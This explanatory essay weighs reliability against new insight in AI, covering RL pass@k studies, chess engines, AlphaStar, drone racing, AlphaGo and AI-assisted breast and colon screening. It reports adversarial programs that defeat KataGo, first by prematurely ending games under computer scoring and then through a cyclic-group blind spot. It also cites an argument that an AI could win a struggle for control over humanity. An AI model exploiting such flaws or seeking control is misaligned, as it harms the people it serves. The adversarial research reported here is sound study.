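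The usual way to test whether reinforcement learning (RL) has added new abilities to a model is to let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds only 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has made existing abilities more reliable. If it also raises pass@256, it has probably added something new to the model, though people may already know it.

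### The case that RL only makes models more reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, extended the range of problems it could solve.

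In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text, but the RL model supplied the next word wherever the two models' first choices differed.

| Attempts | Original model | After RL | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
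| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

RL almost doubled the success rate at one attempt, but this advantage had vanished by 256 attempts. RL did more than lower the original model's temperature, though. When the original model always chose its most likely next word, it solved 17% of the 2024 problems and 13% of the 2025 problems, while the RL model solved 23% of each. A more elaborate method, which favours whole answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, did no better. The hybrid recovered about 90% of RL's gain at one attempt while taking only about 4% of its words from the RL model. RL had thus improved a small number of important choices, although, as the researchers point out, this doesn't prove that the original model could never have made them.

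Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains mathematically why making a model more reliable can reduce the range of problems it solves. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and a model uses each half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first attempt and 99.9% within ten. If RL makes it use the first strategy 90% of the time, it solves 58% on the first attempt but only 86% within ten. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any overall gain in first-attempt success must lower the success rate on some problem. The loss is avoidable if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. More importantly, the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it covers only the case where RL changes how often the model uses each one. It can't show that RL never finds a new strategy.

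Reinforcement learning (RL) might fail to find a solution that the model rarely reaches. In a common RL method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per group, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) similarly found that models learned a new action only after it had succeeded in enough groups of attempts.

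### The case that RL adds abilities

Other experiments found gains that persisted over many attempts. *KARL* (2026) describes RL experiments in which models learned to answer questions by searching through documents. One trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. Another model was trained on a different set of questions, leaving out those that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts, and it still solved 37% of the omitted questions at least some of the time. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could not solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. On the AIME problems, too, the RL model was well ahead at 16 attempts, but it was level with the original model at 256.

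*AuXSpec* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Its model translates descriptions of programs into formal specifications that a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after RL and 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems only after RL and one only before. The gap shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. Many more attempts might therefore narrow it further.

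Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suggest that the answer depends on the task. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to answer questions by searching for information, including questions where the first search reveals what to search for next. On 100 questions of that kind, with up to 64 attempts at each, the original model solved 77, the RL model 81, and a model trained to imitate expert searches 73. RL made no difference to pure mathematics, which the training had not included. The gain over the original model is weak evidence, because the RL model solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that it solved, and a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about one time in nine. The comparison with imitation is clearer, since the RL model solved nine questions that the imitator missed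 and missed only one that it solved. Even so, Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mainly shifted the model towards better strategies it already had.

### When RL makes a difference

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. As Yue and colleagues note, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof with unlimited attempts. Any claim that a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two gives anyone using the model a new ability, even though it is mathematically an increase in reliability.

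The results also depend on how difficult the training problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses. On problems of the original length, RL made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but no more likely to succeed within 128 attempts. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could solve occasionally, success within 128 attempts on longer problems rose by up to 42%. Practice on problems much too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect.

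Outside help can enable a model to solve harder problems. Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied RL. Success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new knowledge presumably came from the teacher. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead rewarded a model for each correct step, which still required someone to know which steps were correct. The step rewards raised the frequency of a behaviour from about 0.5% of attempts to nearly 50%, whereas rewarding only the final result had failed.

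Shen and colleagues found both effects in one experiment. They trained models on human chess games, as in the earlier work on rating caps, then added RL on chess puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out some correct moves that the models had almost never considered, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. The models' success rate on a single attempt rose throughout, but for the larger models, the success rate within sixteen attempts stayed nearly flat. More training on human games often raised the sixteen-attempt rate further than the same amount of computing used for RL.

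## In games, did machines win by precision or by new ideas?

In board games, machines won mainly by searching further and judging positions better than people do. Consistency alone explains only a small part of their lead. In fast video games and drone racing, quick and precise control mattered much more. The evidence is richest for chess, because chess programs, known as engines, can grade every move a person makes.

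### How engines grade human moves

An engine scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player 30 centipawns ahead and the move they actually play leaves them 70 behind, the move has a centipawn loss of 100. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) points out that the same loss can have very different consequences. In a level position it may turn a draw into a defeat, but in an overwhelmingly won position it hardly matters. Researchers therefore often convert scores into chances of winning. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a formula from the chess website Lichess, where c is the score in centipawns:

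Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

A player's chance of winning falls from 50% to 41% after a slip from 0 to −100, but only from 97.5% to 96.5% after a slip from +1,000 to +900.

The average loss per move roughly measures accuracy over a whole game. Lichess ran the engine Stockfish on every world championship game since 1886, and cynosureChess reports the results in *Exact, Exacting*. In some of the earliest games, the two players' averages added up to more than 200 centipawns. In the drawn third game of the 2021 match, Magnus Carlsen averaged 2 and Ian Nepomniachtchi averaged 3, the lowest combined figure in championship history. In the first 12 games of the 2024 match, each player made less than one significant error per game, according to ChessBase's *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match*.

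These figures somewhat overstate the players' skill. The most accurate games tend to be short, with early exchanges that lead to an obvious draw, so players have few chances to go wrong. Modern players also prepare with the engines that later grade them. An engine's evaluations can be wrong too, because its search is limited. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* still uses them as an imperfect benchmark because engines are so much stronger than any person.

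### What strong players get wrong

Some errors are clearly lapses, because the same players make more of them in worse conditions. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) examines 20 grandmasters who played the same opponents in slow and fast games in 1998 and 1999. With about three minutes per move, they made errors on 20% of moves, losing an average of 0.98 pawns per error. With 7.5 seconds per move, they made errors on 27%, losing an average of 1.45 pawns per error. The average loss over all moves nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns. The paper also examines world championship matches in which players had to complete 40 moves before a deadline. Errors increased as the deadline approached and fell as soon as it passed.

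Chess players make more errors when the air in the room is polluted. Künn et al. (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, compared 30,000 tournament moves with readings from air monitors. An increase of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised the chance of an error by 26.3%. MIT's *How Indoor Air Quality Impacts Decision Making* gives the increase as 2.1 percentage points, which implies that players normally erred on about 8% of moves. Polluted air doesn't change what a player knows about chess, so the extra errors are a very pure example of occasion noise.

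Other errors depend more on the position than on the player's condition. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied positions with six pieces or fewer, which computers have solved by working backwards from finished games. In these positions, any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, can be identified as a blunder. The researchers took a set of online moves, half of them blunders, and tried to predict which moves were the blunders. Predictions based on features of the position, such as the share of available moves that were blunders, were right 75% of the time. Predictions based on the players' ratings were right 55% of the time, and those based on the time remaining 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

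Difficult positions could still cause errors by making lapses more likely. But in a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Lapses are unlikely to explain this, because stronger players should have fewer of them. Good players seem more likely to have learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions.

### How much comes from avoiding blunders?

One bad move can decide a game, so it is valuable to avoid blunders. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this by having Stockfish play against itself, weakened by making it randomly choose inferior moves. A full-strength engine could replace a few of one side's moves. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, that side scored about 0.51 without help, 0.71 with one well-timed replacement and 0.82 with two. Five replacements at random moments raised the score only to 0.585. Most of the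 benefit therefore came from preventing an error at the right moment. The weakened engine plays like a club player, though, and top players make far fewer large errors.

The gap between the best chess engines and the best human players is too wide for lapses to explain most of it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is 400 points stronger can expect to score about 0.91 per game. The human record is 2882, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652. The gap of 770 points is approximate because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Vidulich and Tsang cite an earlier study in which world champion Garry Kasparov, whose usual rating was 2750, performed at a level of 2646 when he played several masters at once. Dividing his attention and losing most of his thinking time lowered his performance by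 about 100 points. The study doesn't show how much perfect concentration would have added, but perfect concentration would have to add several times that much to bring a champion level with an engine.

### Search and evaluation

The rest of an engine's lead comes from search (looking ahead through possible moves and replies) and evaluation (judging the positions reached). In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network through games against itself and tested it with different amounts of search. Without search, the program played the network's first choice.

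| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network was the same throughout, so search alone added almost 1,600 points. The first hundred searches made half of the difference, and each tenfold increase after that added less. (Braun measured these ratings against Stockfish, so they aren't directly comparable with human ones.)

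Better evaluation of positions can replace a lot of search. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) matched Stockfish against Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies on a large neural network, with Leela limited to 400 searches per move. To play equally well, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions per move with its own small neural network, and about 4,100,000 with an older evaluation that experts had written by hand. The network therefore cut the search Stockfish needed by a factor of about fifty. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that when Stockfish's developers switched to a network, the engine gained 80 rating points, even though the network was slower to compute and the engine could look only about half as far ahead.

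A program that evaluates moves well enough can play very strong chess without any search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 15 billion of Stockfish's scores for individual moves. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Almost every game soon reached positions that the network had never seen, so it could not have memorised the answers.

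The two parts are hard to separate, however, because the network had learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. Braun's network likewise learned to predict the moves that its own search selected. A program can later produce without searching what it first found by search. Human experts do something similar when years of analysis become intuition, and they can often follow an engine's reasoning once they see the critical line. Much of what engines add in chess is therefore deeper search, either during a game or during training. An engine's evaluation comes closer to insight when it rates a position highly for reasons that experts can't reconstruct.

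### AlphaStar: control or strategy?

Moving a chess piece takes no physical skill, so an engine gains nothing from moving pieces faster or more precisely. In StarCraft II, however, players gather resources, build armies and fight battles in real time, so they need both a good plan and fast, exact control of dozens of units. Researchers can partly separate the effects of planning and control by limiting how fast a program may act and how much it can see.

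DeepMind introduced AlphaStar in January 2019 with recordings of its 5–0 wins over two professional players, TLO and MaNa. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, and DeepMind argued that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Critics replied that the average was misleading. In battles, AlphaStar briefly reached about 1,500 actions per minute, and its clicks were exact, while people waste many of theirs. It could also take in every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera from one area to another.

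One game against MaNa supported the critics. AlphaStar attacked from several sides and pulled each damaged unit out of range just before it died, while the others kept firing. Every professional knows this tactic, but nobody can carry it out so well on several fronts at once, so AlphaStar's advantage was precision rather than a new idea. MaNa then won a live game against a new version that had to use the game's camera. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a few units in a transport, and each time AlphaStar brought its whole army back. The new version had trained for less time, so its defeat doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

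In October 2019 DeepMind described a later version in *Nature*. This version always used a camera and could take no more than 22 actions in any five seconds, which ruled out the extreme bursts. TLO advised on the limits. Playing anonymously online, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races.

This version is best compared with an earlier stage of the same program, which had only learned to imitate human games and ranked above 84% of players. Both had the same limits on speed and view, so faster clicking can't explain the improvement. AlphaStar had learned to choose better actions through reinforcement learning. Some of these were probably better ways to handle units in a fight, so the gain wasn't all due to strategy. Ranking above 99.8% of players also doesn't mean beating the best professionals, as the January version had seemed ready to do. Superhuman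 control probably contributed a good deal to the 10–0 result, but the later version played at a very high level without it.

### Drone racing

Drone racing depends even more on control. Pilots use a video feed from a small drone to steer it through a series of gates, at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres per hour. In 2023 the University of Zurich reported that its autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, who had practised on the course for a week.

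Much of Swift's advantage came from speed and consistency. It responded to its sensors in about 40 milliseconds, while a pilot needs about 220, and its lap times varied less. It also had motion-sensor readings that the pilots lacked. But Swift also flew a different route. In one manoeuvre, a dive combined with a sharp turn, the pilots were faster at the start and the end, yet Swift was faster overall. The researchers suggested that pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while Swift's training had optimised longer stretches of the course. Swift's route counts as deeper search because a pilot can see from a recording why it is faster.

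Swift also had lapses. It lost ten races, eight of them because it collided with a gate or the other drone.

In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. Unlike Swift's races, the competition took place outside the developers' own laboratory. The course was still fixed and known to everyone beforehand, and the main task was to fly a good route as fast as possible without crashing. This leaves much less room for new ideas than StarCraft or Go.

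### Move 37

Go requires no such physical control, so it is a better place to look for new ideas. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Stones near the edge can surround territory in fewer moves because the edge serves as one of the walls. Stones nearer the centre enclose less at first but help in later fights all over the board. Players traditionally regarded the third line from the edge as the best for territory and the fourth as the best for influence over the centre.

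On move 37 of the second game against Lee Sae Dol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to push it towards the edge. The target is normally on the third line, so the opponent gains only a thin strip of territory in return. AlphaGo played its stone on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. This gave AlphaGo influence over the centre but allowed Lee a wider strip along the side, which professionals had learned not to give away.

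Michael Redmond, a commentator and professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off because he assumed that someone had relayed the move incorrectly. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before replying.

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network, which first learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games and then improved by playing against itself, suggested a few promising moves. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search used both networks to try out possible continuations. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human would play move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. The search chose the move anyway because AlphaGo rated the resulting positions highly.

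Later programs, much stronger than AlphaGo, rate move 37 as a very good move but not the only good one, and perhaps not the best. It barely changed either side's chances of winning, and Lee's reply was sound. This doesn't fit well with Hassabis's recollection that the move proved decisive. The stone did prove useful later, but AlphaGo chose its later moves with that stone already on the board, and it might have won just as easily without it.

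### Was it insight or deeper search?

AlphaGo's move 37 was hard to evaluate because it required judging whether the resulting arrangement of stones would be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals at the time judged it differently from AlphaGo. The likely continuations were fairly simple, and the move didn't depend on a long, hidden sequence that experts could check once they saw it. AlphaGo did need its search to find the move, which suggests that its advantage was deeper search. But the network of a recent version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, rates the move as an ordinary candidate before any search, with a probability of about 25%.

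Move 37 was therefore an insight, but a small one. The best players' methods did not lead them to it, and they could not have endorsed it just by looking again. They needed to be better at judging what such positions are worth, and many have since tried to learn this by practising with these programs. AlphaGo's strength probably owed much more to using this kind of judgement on every move than to Move 37 itself.

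*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), written during the match, draws a similar distinction between moves that people miss because they can't consider enough options and moves whose strength they can't see even after the program has played them. Yudkowsky compared the second kind to an air conditioner in the 11th century. Someone at that time with unlimited time to examine designs might come across the right diagram and still throw it away, because they would not know how pressure affects heat. He concluded that when AlphaGo's move looks wrong to a professional, we should assume the professional is mistaken.

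AlphaGo lost the fourth game soon afterwards. Lee's 78th move was brilliant, and AlphaGo had also assigned it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo followed it with several bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". The professionals' surprise at AlphaGo's moves was a good guide to its mistakes in the fourth game, though it had been a poor one in the second.

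### Beating a superhuman Go program

Researchers later found a far more serious bug. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and could look up which moves KataGo was likely to make.

The adversary first learned to make KataGo end the game too early under computer scoring rules, which the researchers blocked with a simple fix. It then learned to exploit a real weakness in KataGo's play. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones that forms a ring. KataGo rates the ring as almost impossible to capture, even when it is in danger. The adversary slowly surrounds it, and by the time KataGo's evaluation changes, it is too late to save the stones.

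| KataGo's search per move | Level of play | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | Top European professional | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | Superhuman | 96% |
| 10 million simulations | Far above any human | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move and was trained with only 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games even with an enormous amount. Search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so a systematic error in those evaluations can also lead the search to bad moves.

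People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then repeatedly beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, without help from a computer. Other amateurs have since beaten further programs in the same way. The adversary itself is a weak player that amateurs can beat easily, even though it can beat KataGo, which can beat every professional who plays normally.

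The weakness proved hard to remove. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that Gleave's team had tested three defences by 2024, training a new adversary against each improved program.

- KataGo's developers had trained it on positions from the attacks. A new adversary won 91% of games.
- The team trained KataGo and its adversaries against each other for nine rounds. The final adversary won 81%.
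- The team built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that may be better at seeing the whole board. An adversary won 78%.

David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told the magazine that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Normal games rarely contain the large rings of stones that exposed this difference. KataGo misjudged such positions consistently, which made the attack more dependable.

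### Does Stockfish understand chess?

Engines have similar blind spots in chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. Even a beginner can see that Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until the draw that follows 50 moves without progress comes within reach of its search. Humans can therefore spot errors in an engine's evaluation of at least some positions, contrary to Yudkowsky's 2016 claim that no human could spot a flaw in a modern chess engine's play with the naked eye.

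According to the post, Leela does no better on these positions, but another network of the same kind has recognised a fortress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela escaped from a losing position against Stockfish by building one. The paper's largest network, without search, gave a draw a probability of 76% and found the only move that saved the game. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its position as seven pawns ahead. It continued to rate it as clearly winning for more than 100 moves. In this case, the network's evaluation without search was more accurate than Stockfish's after a vast search, and closer to a human's judgement.

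None of this helps people beat Stockfish, because fortresses are rare and an opponent has to survive long enough to build one. The post uses this to argue that an AI system could defeat humanity in a struggle for control while remaining worse than people at some tasks. Chess shows that a system can dominate without understanding everything its opponents understand, but it can't show how often such gaps would matter outside games. People have exploited such gaps in Go, and they might have more ways to do so outside games than they have in chess.

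According to a reply to the post, the gap has lasted because code that recognises fortresses has usually added too little strength to justify the extra complexity. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games between versions of the engine, and a version that handled fortresses properly might be slightly weaker overall.

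## In medicine, do machines read more steadily or see more than doctors do?

Machines do both, but the large trials have mostly measured steadier reading. In breast screening and colonoscopy, AI mainly helps doctors find things they can recognise once they look in the right place. In a few other tasks, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, machines use information that doctors did not know was there. Medicine is a good place to tell the two apart because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often supplies the ground truth, the correct answer against which a judgment is scored.

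### How often radiologists disagree

Radiologists seem to disagree with themselves about as often as they disagree with each other. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. Their new readings differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases, and from their own earlier report in 32%. The study is too small for the gap between those figures to mean much. But if the disagreement came mainly from some radiologists being stricter than others, they should have agreed with themselves more often than with their colleagues. Most of it therefore looks like occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times.

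Other studies with a second reading found similar rates. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each judged 65 lung scans twice and changed their verdict on 11 to 21 of them. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and gave the same grade in 69% of cases. Nearly all the other grades changed by one step.

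Radiologists disagree about the same X-ray for several reasons. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured how well they agreed about six findings on chest X-rays, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between individual readers was 0.18 for nodules and 0.51 for fractures. Agreement between panels of three that voted was higher, at 0.37 and 0.64. Readers disagreed about fractures mainly because some of them missed subtle ones, but they disagreed about fluid in the lungs because they drew the line between normal and abnormal in different places. Using a single machine removes both kinds of disagreement, though only the missed fractures are lapses.

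Most errors radiologists make are failures to notice something. Brady puts the everyday error rate at 3% to 5% and attributes 60% to 80% of errors to perception, meaning the radiologist missed an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. A review of 1,269 errors at one US Army medical centre found that in 42%, the radiologist had not reported a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. Only 9% came from faulty reasoning about an abnormality the radiologist had seen.

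Fatigue adds to these errors. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their average AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. AUC is the chance that a reader or model rates a random patient with the condition as more suspicious than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

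### Colonoscopy late in the session

Tiredness had a much larger effect in a Chinese study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined two randomised trials with 1,780 patients and compared examinations early and late in each half-day. Some doctors had help from a program that marks possible growths on the screen, some from a program that monitors how quickly and carefully they withdraw the camera, and some from both.

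| Help from AI | Patients with an adenoma found, early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Withdrawal monitor | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Growth detector | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

Without help, doctors found adenomas less than half as often in late sessions as in early ones. In the last hour of the afternoon, they found none in 54 patients. The decline disappeared when doctors used the withdrawal monitor, which makes them examine the bowel as carefully at the end of a session as at the start. The monitor doesn't need to recognise adenomas, so its benefit comes almost entirely from consistency. Detection still fell in the group with only the growth detector, although that group was small enough that the fall could be due to chance.

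AI also helped early in the session, so tiredness can't explain the whole gain. Even fresh doctors hurry and overlook small growths. Time of day may matter less elsewhere, since Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detection fell only from 26.1% in the morning to 21.0% in the afternoon. The trial also didn't randomly assign patients to times of day.

A more recent trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, points the same way. AI raised the detection rate by 11.0% before noon and by 15.6% after it. The extra adenomas were almost all 5 millimetres or smaller, and AI made no clear difference to the number of larger ones. (None of this measures whether doctors lose skill by relying on the software.)

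### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on breast screening comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

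*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

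| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were cancers in situ, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. About half of these were of the most aggressive grade.

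The result for interval cancers is less clear. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. ecancer overstates the result by presenting the 12% reduction as established.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Each extra cancer that would otherwise have surfaced in those two years should have lowered the later count by about one, so apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many were of each kind.

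Large studies without random assignment also found more cancers with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) cites increases of 17% and 18% in two of them. The second is a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), which covered more than 460,000 women. Its radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is less reliable than MASAI's. In November 2026, England started a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

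### Were the missed cancers visible?

MASAI can't show directly how much of the gain came from steadier reading, but its design suggests that much of it did. Only a radiologist could recall a woman for more tests, and the radiologist usually had a marked area to examine. Radiologists may sometimes have recalled a woman because of a high score alone, but most of the extra cancers were probably visible to a doctor once the software had pointed them out.

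Interval cancers allow a more direct test, because researchers can go back to the earlier mammogram and look for signs of the tumour. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women in southern Sweden. Two experienced radiologists saw no sign of the tumour on 61% of the mammograms. They saw signs on 26% that were too faint for missing them to count as a mistake, and judged that the original readers had missed or misread a visible cancer on the other 13%.

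An earlier version of MASAI's software then scored the same mammograms. It normally gives its top score to about a tenth of all screening mammograms, so we would expect about a tenth of these women's mammograms to get that score by chance.

| In hindsight, radiologists saw | Mammograms | Top scores expected by chance | Actual top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least faint signs | 169 | 17 | 96 |
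| Nothing | 260 | 26 | 47 |

The software gave 79 more top scores than expected to cancers that were visible in hindsight, and 21 more than expected to those that were not. By this rough measure, a radiologist could have seen about four fifths of what the software detected. The other fifth could be real information that radiologists can't use, or it could reflect some other difference between these women and the general population. For example, they had unusually dense breasts, which may affect the scores.

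The share of cancers that count as visible depends heavily on what the reviewers know. In a study that Brady cites, radiologists found signs of cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew where the cancer had later appeared. Lång's reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer, so they may have counted as visible some tumours that nobody could reasonably have spotted.

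Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reduced this problem by mixing 90 normal mammograms in with the interval cancers. Three radiologists judged that 37 of 119 cancers, or 31%, had been visible enough to investigate. A different AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51.4% of those, but to only 13.4% of the cancers where the radiologists saw nothing. The paper treats this 13.4% as a sign that the system can find cancers invisible to humans. But it also reports that 13.4% of women without breast cancer score 50 or more, so the system flagged the invisible cancers no more often than it flags healthy women.

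Missing a cancer that is visible in hindsight isn't always a lapse. Of the 37 that Subelack's radiologists judged visible, 15 had led to further tests at the original screening, including some biopsies, but those tests had not found the cancer. The doctors had noticed something in these cases, so paying closer attention to the mammogram might not have helped.

Improving the software has not clearly helped it find cancers that radiologists miss, either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given the top score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. Among interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

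### Cancer risk in scans that look normal

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to look for women who might have cancer despite a normal-looking mammogram. Its software, AISmartDensity, combines three models, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, estimate how likely her breast tissue is to hide a tumour, and look for suspicious signs. Researchers applied it to about 60,000 normal mammograms and invited the women with roughly the top 7% of scores. Half of those who agreed to take part were to have an MRI scan, which is more sensitive than a mammogram but too expensive to offer everyone.

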